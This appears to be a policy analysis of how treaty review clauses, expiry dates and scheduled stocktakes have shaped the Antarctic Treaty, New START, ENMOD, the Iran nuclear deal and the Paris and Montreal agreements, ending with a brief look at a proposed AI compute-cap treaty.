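Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty lets these countries keep their claims without requiring others to recognise them. Nothing a government does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new one. If the treaty collapsed, the claimants might have to defend their territory. The United States and Russia, which have made no formal claims but keep any grounds they have for one, might decide to make claims of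 their own.

A government would also find it hard to confine a review to one subject, because the conference would examine how the whole treaty operates, and all 58 parties would be invited. A delegation that wanted stricter rules on tourism might face complaints about territorial claims, or complaints that 29 of the parties have no say in decisions.

The parties have less need for a review in any case, because their consultative meetings can adopt new rules. That is how they made their largest change, a ban on mining. In June 1988 they had adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls. Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, and France soon joined it in proposing a ban. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, the parties negotiated a replacement, the Protocol on Environmental Protection (Madrid Protocol), in four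 sessions of a special meeting and adopted it on 4 October 1991. Some governments had hoped to finish that June, partly to forestall a review of the treaty itself, so the review clause may have sped up the negotiations even though nobody used it.

The Protocol's detailed rules on subjects such as waste, wildlife and pollution from ships are in annexes. The Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) shows that consultative meetings can amend these annexes without reopening the main text. A committee open to all parties to the Protocol advises the meetings on which rules need updating.

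New measures still need the approval of all the consultative parties, which has become a serious obstacle. In 2005 the parties adopted an annex on liability for environmental emergencies such as oil spills. Twenty years later it had not entered into force. *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025), from the South African news outlet Daily Maverick, lists nine countries that had not approved it, including the United States, China and India. At the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, China and Russia opposed special protection for emperor penguins, and India objected to making Türkiye a consultative party.

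Evan Bloom, a former American diplomat, writes in *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg* that the foundation of the Antarctic treaties is sound because they keep the peace and allow scientists to work, but that "not much is happening" on improving governance and responding to climate change. The separate commission that manages Antarctic fishing has also stalled. It promised a network of marine protected areas in 2009 but has created only two, the last a decade ago, according to a campaigners' statement in The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*.

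These failures don't make a review conference more useful, because China or Russia could refuse to ratify an amendment on penguins as easily as they can refuse to approve a measure at an annual meeting.

### A treaty that too few parties wanted to review

The review clause of the 1978 convention on environmental warfare, known as ENMOD, is dormant for a different reason. The convention's parties promise not to manipulate natural processes, such as the weather, as a weapon against one another if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". They first reviewed the convention in September 1984, when 35 of them attended, and last reviewed it in September 1992.

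A third conference would have needed little support. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* explains that a majority of the parties can request a conference once five years have passed since the last one. If ten years pass without one, the UN secretary-general must ask all the parties whether they want a conference, and must convene it if a third of them or ten, whichever is fewer, say yes. The convention has 78 parties, so ten would have been enough, but fewer than ten said yes when the secretary-general asked.

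The parties still had issues to discuss. At the reviews, some had tried to clarify or remove the threshold of "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, which leaves smaller attacks outside the ban, but they could not reach consensus. Few people outside the negotiations were paying attention. *How Much is Too Much?* (Paul 1992), a report on a Canadian workshop held to prepare for the 1992 review, called the convention "little known" and noted that nobody had yet applied it rigorously.

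The Antarctic Treaty and ENMOD have both gone more than thirty years without a review, which has mostly been useful for the Antarctic Treaty but looks like neglect for ENMOD. To tell such cases apart, it helps to ask whether another body keeps the rules current and whether any party would gain by calling a review conference.

In Antarctica, the consultative meetings keep the rules current, though more slowly than they used to. Any single consultative party can force a review conference, but none has requested one in 35 years. This suggests that none of them expected the gains to outweigh the risk to the treaty.

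ENMOD has no regular meetings between reviews. It provides for a committee of experts, but only for particular problems that a party raises, so nobody is responsible for checking whether new techniques have made the ban too narrow. The low response to the secretary-general is weak evidence that no party would gain from a conference, because as many as nine could have wanted one and still not obtained it. The neglect may have done little harm if governments have no interest in environmental weapons, but the parties have no regular occasion to find out whether that is still true.

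The first question must be what the other body achieves, because a body can meet regularly and achieve little, as the stalled annual meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention show.

### What changes in 2048?

The Madrid Protocol has a review clause of its own, which becomes available on 14 January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect. Until then, its main text can change only if all the consultative parties agree. Article 25, which the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* reproduces in full, then adds a second procedure:

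1. Any consultative party may request a conference to review how the Protocol is operating. If nobody asks, there is no conference.
2. To adopt an amendment, the conference needs a majority of the Protocol's parties, including three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. There were 26 of those, so at least 20 must agree.
3. The amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 from 1991.
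4. A proposal to change the mining ban must include a binding legal regime for mining. The regime must provide a way to decide whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions, and it must protect the interests of countries with and without territorial claims.
5. If an amendment to the ban has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol. It leaves two years later.

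The second procedure is only slightly easier than the first. All 26 of the 1991 states must ratify, and because they make up more than three-quarters of the current 29 consultative parties, their ratification would also meet the three-quarters requirement. Only the three countries that became consultative parties later would lose their veto.

Neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the Protocol has an expiry date, and the mining ban continues if no government acts on the 2048 date. Yet people often describe 2048 as the year the treaty or the ban expires. The World Economic Forum (2018), for example, wrote that the consultative parties could then reject the ban and start extracting Antarctica's minerals. The misunderstanding was common enough by 2016 that the 29 consultative parties unanimously adopted a resolution, proposed by the United States, partly to correct it (MercoPress, 2016). In it they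 also promised to keep the ban "as a matter of highest priority". They repeated the correction in a declaration at Helsinki in 2023, but neither text is legally binding.

### Would anyone gain from a review of the mining ban?

The ban can't expire by itself, so the argument about 2048 is about whether a government will want to use the review clause. Daily Maverick (2024) argues that official reassurances give this too little weight. It accepts that the ban has no end date but points out that a single country can start a review, and that the United States wanted a way to lift the ban during the 1991 negotiations on the Protocol. Daily Maverick's reporting on the Helsinki declaration also says that a country that disliked the result of a review might then withdraw.

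Leaving would be harder than this suggests, because a country can use the exit in Article 25 only after the conference has adopted a change to the mining ban, complete with a legal regime for mining. Seven of the 26 original states could prevent that by withholding their support. The danger is that twenty of them support mining and one or two then refuse to ratify the change. Countries that wanted to mine could then give notice in 2051 and leave in 2053 at the earliest. They would still belong to the Antarctic Treaty, but it doesn't mention mining.

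The parties could also meet the condition of negotiating a mining regime, since they spent years writing one in the 1980s. But they would have to settle who may license a mine on land that three countries claim, without deciding whose land it is.

The strongest evidence of interest in Antarctic minerals concerns Russia. Its state geological company, Rosgeo, has surveyed 4.5 million square kilometres of the Southern Ocean for oil and gas, according to Daily Maverick's *The Empire strikes ice* (2025). Russia calls its work in Antarctica scientific research, which the Protocol allows. A Russian paper submitted to the Hiroshima meeting reported seismic surveys in 2024–25, some of them off the only part of the continent that no country claims. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) cites tracking data that place the survey ship in the Baltic during the same season, and concludes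 that the crew probably faked the ship's position to hide illegal prospecting.

False position signals would be hard to explain on an ordinary scientific voyage, but they don't show what the crew was looking for. Geologists and oil companies can use the same seismic equipment. Politicians have begun to take the accusation seriously. In February 2026, Jim Risch, the chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, publicly called Russia's surveys a violation, according to allAfrica's *US Senate Chair*.

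These surveys are better evidence that a government might evade the ban than that it will try to repeal it. If Russia can look for oil under the name of research, it has little reason to call a conference where the other parties would ask about its ships. Those parties don't have to wait until 2048 to ask. Under Articles 18 to 20 of the Protocol, a government that disputes another's reading of the mining ban can demand consultations. If the two don't agree within twelve months on how to resolve the dispute, the government that raised it can take the case to an international tribunal.

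Melting ice is the other concern, because it could expose rock that may contain copper, gold and cobalt. A recent study in *Nature Climate Change* estimates that Antarctica's ice-free area could grow by up to 120,000 square kilometres, or about 550 per cent, over the next three centuries, according to El Español's *La Antártida rompe las reglas geopolíticas* (2026). The Week's *Valuable minerals under Antarctica’s melting ice could mean a drilling-ban reversal* gives thirty years for the same increase, which is probably a mistake, since it also quotes the study as expecting mining to become more viable "over the coming centuries". If the increase takes three centuries, relatively little of the new land would be exposed by 2048. The largest areas are likely to appear on territory claimed by Argentina, Chile and Britain, each of which could block any change to the ban.

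Demand for minerals could rise much sooner than the ice retreats. The Week cites a forecast that the world will use 42 million tonnes of copper a year by 2040, up from 28 million now. If prices rise, several governments might decide at once that they would gain from mining. Prince Albert II of Monaco has urged governments to start thinking about the 2048 review now, according to a conference report from Spain's environment ministry, MITECO. Governments previously took just over three years to move from a treaty that permitted mining to one that banned it. If they all changed their minds again, they could lift the ban before 2048 by unanimous agreement, but they would still have to put a legal regime for mining in its place.

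## What happens when an arms control treaty expires?

When an arms control treaty expires, its parties may lawfully build whatever it limited, but they don't always do so. After the SALT I Interim Agreement expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union kept to its limits for years. Inspections and data exchanges under New START stopped well before its legal caps ended on 5 February 2026, and only one of its two parties has promised to respect the caps since. The ABM and INF treaties between Washington and Moscow had no end date, but both ended when the United States withdrew.

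### Two deadlines for New START

New START took effect on 5 February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to cut their forces to its limits. Both met the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The treaty then had three years left of its original ten, and Article XIV let the two governments extend it by up to five more. The Obama administration had briefly considered an extension in 2016 but never raised it with Russia.

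The first Trump administration wanted a different treaty that included China. Agence France-Presse reported that the administration's late talks with Russia broke down because it also insisted on tougher verification and on doing more about tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range arms that Russia has many more of than the United States. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before New START was due to expire, and agreed with Russia to extend it for the full five years. If the treaty had taken effect three weeks earlier in 2011, the deadline would have fallen under Trump, and the treaty might well have ended then.

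Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said the United States would use the five years for further diplomacy. The two governments began talks that summer, but the United States broke them off after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### Inspections, data and caps

| Part of the treaty | When it stopped | How |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | 2020 | Both sides paused them during the pandemic and never resumed them |
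| Exchange of data | 2023 | Russia suspended its participation, and the United States then withheld its own data |
| Legal caps on weapons | 5 February 2026 | The treaty expired |

Satellites can count silos and submarines but can't show how many warheads a missile carries. Inspectors at the bases could check that, but neither side had any there after 2020. In February 2023 President Putin said Russia couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The Kremlin added that it was not withdrawing from the treaty and would respect the caps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). By late March a senior Russian diplomat said Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, 2023).

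The United States then published its own totals, 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and asked Russia to do the same (HSToday's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate*). Russia did not, and its last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the cap.

With so little margin, the lack of inspections soon made it hard to establish whether Russia was complying with the treaty. In January 2025 the US State Department reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit during 2024. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) quotes the department's finding that Russia had not gone far above the limits but might have exceeded the warhead cap by a small number for part of the year. The caps still seem to have restrained Russia, though the United States could no longer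 confirm that Russia was staying within them.

### An offer without an answer

In September 2025, Putin proposed keeping the treaty's central limits for another year. His proposal required only a promise from the two presidents, whereas extending the treaty itself would have required ratification. Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but his government sent no formal reply before the treaty expired.

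Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, defends that decision in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* He argues that Russia had violated the treaty for years and was offering limits without verification, so the United States would in effect have bound only itself. In *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, Knox (2026) urges both countries to honour the treaty's limits while they negotiate a successor, which she thought could take months or years.

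Schneider is right that nobody could have checked the promise properly. But the United States had declared fewer warheads than the cap allowed, and it could have dropped a one-year promise as soon as it saw signs of a Russian build-up. The American government also objected that China was not included. *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate". This is a better reason to reject another ten-year treaty with Russia alone than to refuse a one-year promise, because China could not have caught up in a year.

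The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that Russia and the United States, meeting in Abu Dhabi, had recognised the need to start arms control talks soon. Axios had reported that the negotiators also discussed observing the limits informally for six months, but Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)).

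### Since February 2026

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep to New START's limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, also reports that DiNanno noted that the United States has warheads in storage that it could deploy if the president ordered it. Another American official later explicitly rejected Putin's offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". In 2027, Russia will consider whether to keep observing the limits.

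Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. China has refused to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", arguing that Russia and the United States should make cuts first. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow and Washington were not in dialogue and that Russia saw no point in further proposals. By 28 September Peskov was saying that talks should have resumed "yesterday" (AsiaOne's *Kremlin says Russia-US arms control talks should have resumed 'yesterday'* (2026)). Three days later, according to Life.ru, Putin said they could begin the next day if Washington was interested.

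Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's declaration.

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia had about 1,796 strategic warheads deployed in March 2026. The same team's *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* gives the American figure as about 1,770 in February. Neither total shows a breach of the old cap of 1,550, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while the estimates include all the weapons kept at bomber bases. Russia's missile warheads alone add up to an estimated 1,596, but estimates made without inspections aren't precise enough to prove such a small excess. The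 team thinks Russia has remained within the limits.

The Russian estimate was 1,718 a year earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty's lapse can't explain this rise, because SIPRI's count, as reported by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, was already 1,796 in January 2026, when the treaty was still in force. That was the fourth yearly increase in a row. Russia's test of its new Sarmat missile in May 2026 is not evidence of a breakout either, since New START allowed both sides to replace old missiles with new ones.

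Kristensen and colleagues calculate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent using the missiles and bombers it already has. It could arm the bombers within days, but the submarines would take months and the land-based missiles several years. Knox estimates that both countries could double their deployed forces within a few years. Nine months is therefore too short to tell what the expiry will lead to. The Federation of American Scientists expects each government to plan for the worst, because both designed their modernisation programmes assuming the other would stay within the limits.

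### How earlier treaties ended

| Agreement | Duration | End | What the parties did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Until the end of 1936, then until two years after any party's notice | 31 December 1936, after notice from Japan | Japan built larger battleships; Britain, France and the United States agreed on looser limits |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Five years | 3 October 1977 | Both kept to the limits while negotiating |
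| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 13 June 2002, after notice from the United States | The United States built defences the treaty had banned |
| START I | Fifteen years, extendable by five years at a time | 5 December 2009 | Both stayed below the limits and signed New START |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | 2 August 2019, after notice from the United States | Both fielded missiles the treaty had banned |

The SALT I Interim Agreement took effect in October 1972 and froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. In September 1977, shortly before the agreement expired and with a successor still under negotiation, each government announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with it as long as the other showed similar restraint. They signed the SALT II treaty in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, but both countries broadly observed its limits until 1986, when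 President Reagan abandoned them.

Neither side gave up much by observing this restraint. The freeze covered launchers but not warheads, so each side could enlarge its arsenal by putting several warheads on one missile. The agreement's short duration had also helped it through Congress. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers against 1,054 American ones, and when Congress approved it, it asked that any future treaty give the two sides equal forces. A permanent freeze at those numbers would have met much stronger opposition.

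START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, capped each side at 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. By 2009 the United States and Russia each deployed far fewer. The treaty allowed a five-year extension, but neither government wanted one. Russia disliked the constant presence of American monitors at its missile factory in Votkinsk, and the preamble to New START, the treaty that replaced START I, lists simpler and less costly verification as an aim. On 4 December 2009, the day before START I expired, Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to keep working in its spirit. They signed New START four months later, and it took effect in February 2011.

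The main loss in the meantime was inspections, which stopped for more than a year. A five-year extension would have kept them going but given the negotiators less reason to hurry.

The treaty texts show that from October 1977 until START I took effect in December 1994, no treaty in force capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia). Many accounts of New START's end, including Knox's, nevertheless describe the absence of limits as something not seen since 1972. After START I expired in 2009, the two countries had only the 2002 Moscow Treaty, whose ceiling of 2,200 deployed warheads was to apply on a single day, 31 December 2012. Article XIV of New START ended that treaty in February 2011, before the ceiling applied, although the Congressional Research Service says it lapsed in 2012. New START's expiry in February 2026 was unusual politically,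 because in 1977 and 2009 the two governments were negotiating a successor and had both promised restraint.

### Japan's notice of 1934

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It ended in 1936 because Japan gave notice, though people often say that it expired. Under Article XXIII, 1936 was the earliest it could end, and it would have continued if nobody had given notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936, and one country's notice was enough to end it for all five.

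The treaty allowed Japan three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as the United States or Britain. Japan's naval leaders wanted equality, but the other two countries refused. By 1934 Japanese designers were already working on the *Yamato* class, ships almost twice the treaty's maximum size.

The date still affected what Japan did, because the treaty had no ordinary exit before then. If the first possible end had been 1946, Japan would have had to wait or break its promise openly. It probably wouldn't have waited long. It had seized Manchuria in 1931, and after other members of the League of Nations condemned the conquest, it announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League. An openly illegal Japanese programme might at least have prompted the other treaty parties to start building sooner.

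### The Iran deal's staggered sunsets

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had several end dates. Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, if highly enriched, a bomb. In return, other governments lifted sanctions. The deal was only politically binding, but UN Security Council Resolution 2231 gave parts of it legal force.

| Planned date | What would end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN limits on Iran's trade in conventional arms |
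| October 2023 | UN limits on its ballistic missile programme |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including the power to restore earlier UN sanctions |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium |
| January 2031 | The limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could keep |
| January 2041 | Special monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

Negotiators chose the staggered dates as a compromise over how long Iran should accept special restrictions. Opponents in the United States argued that the deal only postponed an Iranian bomb. Trump cited the sunset clauses as one of his reasons for leaving the deal in May 2018, almost eight years before the centrifuge cap was due to end. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, against the 3.67 per cent the deal allowed.

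Britain, France and Germany stayed in the Iran nuclear deal and could still use its strongest penalty, *snapback*. Any remaining participant could notify the Security Council of serious non-performance. The old UN sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not stop the sanctions from returning, but the power to trigger snapback would expire on 18 October 2025.

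The three governments triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, early enough for the thirty days to end before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. They offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They judged Iran's response inadequate. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay won only four of the Council's fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

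The end date largely explains why the Europeans acted that August, though it did not create the dispute, which by then included American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. They had tolerated Iran's breaches for six years because they could always respond later, but in 2025 they were running out of time to do so. With a later end date, they could have kept the threat in reserve while inspectors tried to return to the damaged sites, though Iran might have used the extra time to delay, as the three governments suspected. A party whose power to punish is about to expire has a reason to use it regardless of the other side's latest conduct.

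### Two treaties without an end date

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day as the five-year SALT I agreement, had no expiry date but required a joint review every five years. It restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither side would feel driven to build more missiles to overcome them. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. He wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and argued that the Cold War reasons for the treaty no longer applied. He did not cite cheating as a reason. Russia had refused to loosen the treaty enough to permit the planned system, and a scheduled review could not have forced it to agree.

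Cheating was central to the end of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia denied. The Trump administration gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw. It also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was building missiles of the same range. Kristensen and colleagues report that debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had fired the 9M729 there.

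The INF Treaty was permanent, but its inspections ended in 2001, thirteen years after it took effect. By then both sides had destroyed their declared missiles, and the negotiators hadn't planned for someone developing a new one. American officials later said Russia began doing so in the mid-2000s. Inspectors restricted to the old declared sites might have missed the programme anyway, but Russia knew that they could no longer come.

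### Do end dates cause collapse?

Among these cases, treaties with end dates did not clearly fare worse than permanent ones. The permanent INF and ABM treaties lasted longest, at 31 and 30 years, but the SALT and START agreements, which had end dates, together gave the two countries nearly continuous limits or mutual restraint from 1972 to 1986 and again from 1994. Half a dozen famous treaties are too few to establish a rate of failure, but they show that a government that wants to leave a permanent treaty can end it in six months.

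These cases also offer little support for the theory that governments cheat more as a treaty nears its end. Russia's clearest violation was of the INF Treaty, which had no expiry date. Russia stopped carrying out much of New START three years before it expired, but it did so because of the war in Ukraine, and both Russia and the United States seem to have stayed at or near the treaty's caps until the last day.

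An end date matters most when neither side is determined to leave but the two can't agree on how to continue. The Trump administration could have withdrawn from New START on three months' notice at any time after January 2025, but it would have had to name the extraordinary events that justified leaving and take the blame. It didn't withdraw, though Trump disliked the treaty, and in February 2026 he could end the caps by not replying to Putin. If the treaty had had another five years to run, its legal caps might have lasted at least a while longer, though inspectors would still have needed Russia's permission to return.

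## Can scheduled stocktakes replace renegotiation?

New START's limits were part of its text, so the parties could change them only by agreeing on new text. The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted in 2015, contains no national limits. Each government chooses its own target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and submits a new one every five years. Starting with the 2025 round, each submission follows a *stocktake* of collective progress, which informs the new targets but doesn't dictate them. The parties have revised their commitments twice without amending the agreement, once before the first stocktake and once after it.

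### What Paris requires

The Paris Agreement aims to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and if possible to 1.5°C. Its first stocktake took place in 2023, targets for 2035 were due in February 2025, and the second stocktake is due in 2028.

The Paris Agreement requires governments to submit climate pledges but not to meet them. When governments adopted the agreement, they also decided that parties "shall" submit each pledge at least nine to twelve months before the relevant annual meeting, according to the UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat. Article 4 requires each government to pursue domestic measures aimed at its target, but describes the target only as something the government "intends to achieve". Under the same article, each new pledge "will", not "shall", go beyond the last. This *ratchet* is therefore more an expectation than a duty, and the committee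 that oversees compliance cannot impose penalties.

About 95 per cent of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for new climate pledges, according to Carbon Brief's article *UNEP*. By the end of September, 64 of the 194 parties had submitted one, according to the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025). The annual climate conference, held in Brazil that November, had more effect than the deadline. During that month 53 parties submitted pledges, helping to bring the total to 128 by the end of the year, by UNDP's count.

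By 31 August 2026 the secretariat had received 127 pledges on behalf of 154 parties, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). There are more parties than pledges because the European Union submits one pledge for all its members. About forty parties had still not submitted a pledge eighteen months after the deadline. Participation was higher than in the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, though pledges are due only once every five years.

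### The first stocktake

The 2023 stocktake ended at a conference in Dubai, where governments agreed to move away from fossil fuels and to triple the world's renewable energy capacity. Ninety per cent of the parties that have since submitted pledges say the stocktake informed their pledges. This is self-reported, and a government can cite the stocktake without changing its target.

In November 2026 the parties could not agree to repeat the promise on fossil fuels. The last draft at the Antalya conference left it out, and the European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the talks overran by almost 50 hours and ended without an overall agreement. The parties' pledges stayed in place because no government needs the others' consent to make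 one. In that respect the Paris cycle is more robust than renegotiation, in which one state's refusal can block an agreement for everyone.

### Have the pledges become stronger?

Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much the world will warm this century. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections were 3 to 3.5°C, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025).

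| Year of UNEP's estimate | If governments meet their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the improvement in the 2025 figures to changes in method and expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. It concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". The United States left the agreement in January 2026, for the second time. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* attributes the worse 2026 outlook to the US departure and upward revisions of past emissions.

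The American departure also made the gap between promises and policies look smaller. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP had replaced the American pledge in its calculations with current American policies. A stocktake that reports only this gap can show an improvement when a government abandons its promise.

The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* compares the yearly change in energy-related carbon dioxide emissions implied by each of the three rounds of climate pledges. The first round, in 2016, implied a rise of 0.6 per cent, and the second, around the 2021 Glasgow conference, implied a fall of about 1 per cent. The latest round implies a rise of 0.4 per cent, or a fall of 0.3 per cent if governments also meet the targets they made conditional, for example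 on foreign aid.

Together, the latest pledges are weaker than the previous ones, but most governments may still have followed the ratchet. A country can promise lower emissions in 2035 than in 2030 and still plan to cut more slowly than it promised in Glasgow. The total also no longer includes the American pledge, and the ratchet doesn't apply to a country that leaves.

### The cycle or cheaper technology?

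Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The timing seems to suggest that the Paris Agreement helped, but clean technology also advanced much faster than expected. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) says that since 2015 the world has added renewable capacity at three times the forecast rate, and solar at seven times.

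Comparing the years before and after 2015 means attributing both changes to the Paris Agreement. The changes are also hard to separate, because governments that subsidised solar power to meet their targets helped manufacturers expand and lower their prices. UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions, but governments might have adopted some of them without the agreement.

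A narrower test looks at what changes when a new round of pledges arrives, because gradual trends such as falling solar panel prices wouldn't cause a sudden change at that point. By this test, the Glasgow round made the promises considerably stronger, while the 2025 round achieved very little. The outlook for emissions, however, has barely changed. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, about the same as in 2021, and describes collective action as having "essentially stalled" for five years.

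The United States was still a party throughout 2025, when its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's. Electricity demand grew, coal power recovered and the Trump administration supported fossil fuels. Membership did not restrain a government that had decided to change course. The evidence is more consistent with the cycle having a modest role, which is to give willing governments a deadline for announcements.

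### Why the Montreal Protocol worked better

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also relies on scheduled assessments, but the parties use them to set binding limits. The parties first agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. After the panels' first reports, the parties agreed in 1990 to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries.

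The Montreal Protocol's ratchet was stronger than the Paris Agreement's because its parties could tighten the cuts on a listed chemical by a decision that bound all of them within months, without ratification. Under Paris, each government sets its own target and need not meet it. Montreal's members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage. In addition, the fairly small number of companies that made CFCs could sell substitutes instead.

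The shortcut cannot be used to add a new chemical to the protocol, which still requires an amendment that governments must ratify. According to Finke, no party has left the protocol or the 1985 convention it is based on.

### Why security is harder

If France cuts its emissions by an extra million tonnes, it bears the cost and every country gets slightly less warming, but Germany can't use the extra cut to threaten France. If France gives up more weapons than a rival does, the rival may gain a military advantage. States will therefore hesitate to pledge more than their rivals, and a voluntary ratchet relies on some state doing so.

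A state also gains more from secretly breaching a security treaty than a climate agreement. Concealing missiles might let it win a confrontation, while concealing some of its coal burning saves it money. A stocktake of collective progress is of little use for security treaties because a state needs to know what weapons its rival has.

Security treaties may also need to raise their limits, which neither ratchet was designed to do. The Paris Agreement lets a government revise its pledge at any time, but only to make it more ambitious. States in an arms treaty may need higher limits because an outsider is arming, and an AI treaty may need to loosen its limits because the danger itself has diminished.

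Finke's imagined agreement would raise its cap on AI computing power in steps, each dependent on a *relaxation condition* such as agreed progress in making AI safe. He borrows from the 1985 ozone convention, in which governments promised research first and left the limits for later. Because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion, Finke would impose limits at once and decide afterwards on the conditions for loosening them. He warns that companies would have a strong incentive to meet the wording of a condition regardless of its purpose, so whoever assesses progress would face more pressure when limits are about to loosen.

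### Two states and two caps

Suppose states A and B each have 1,000 deployed warheads and declare a cap of 1,000. Every January, independent inspectors publish what they found in both countries. Either state may lower its cap immediately but must give twelve months' notice before raising it. Each thinks it would be in danger if the other had 200 more warheads than it did.

A has to consider the worst case, which is the number of warheads B could hide from the inspectors plus the number it could build above its cap before the next assessment.

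| Inspections and production | B could hide | B could build before the next assessment | Largest possible lead | Is A safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough yearly inspections; 100 warheads a year | 50 | 100 | 150 | Yes |
| Weak yearly inspections; 100 a year | 150 | 100 | 250 | No |
| Thorough yearly inspections; 240 a year | 50 | 240 | 290 | No |
| Thorough inspections every three months; 240 a year | 50 | 60 | 110 | Yes |

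Under the conditions in the first row, A could safely cut first. If it reduced its force to 960, B's largest possible lead would be 190, still below the danger point. If the next assessment showed that B had followed, A could cut again. If not, A could stay at 960 or give notice that it would return to 1,000. The two states could partly disarm this way without negotiating each step. The parallel promises made when the SALT I agreement expired in 1977 were a simpler version of this, because each government tied its restraint to the other's.

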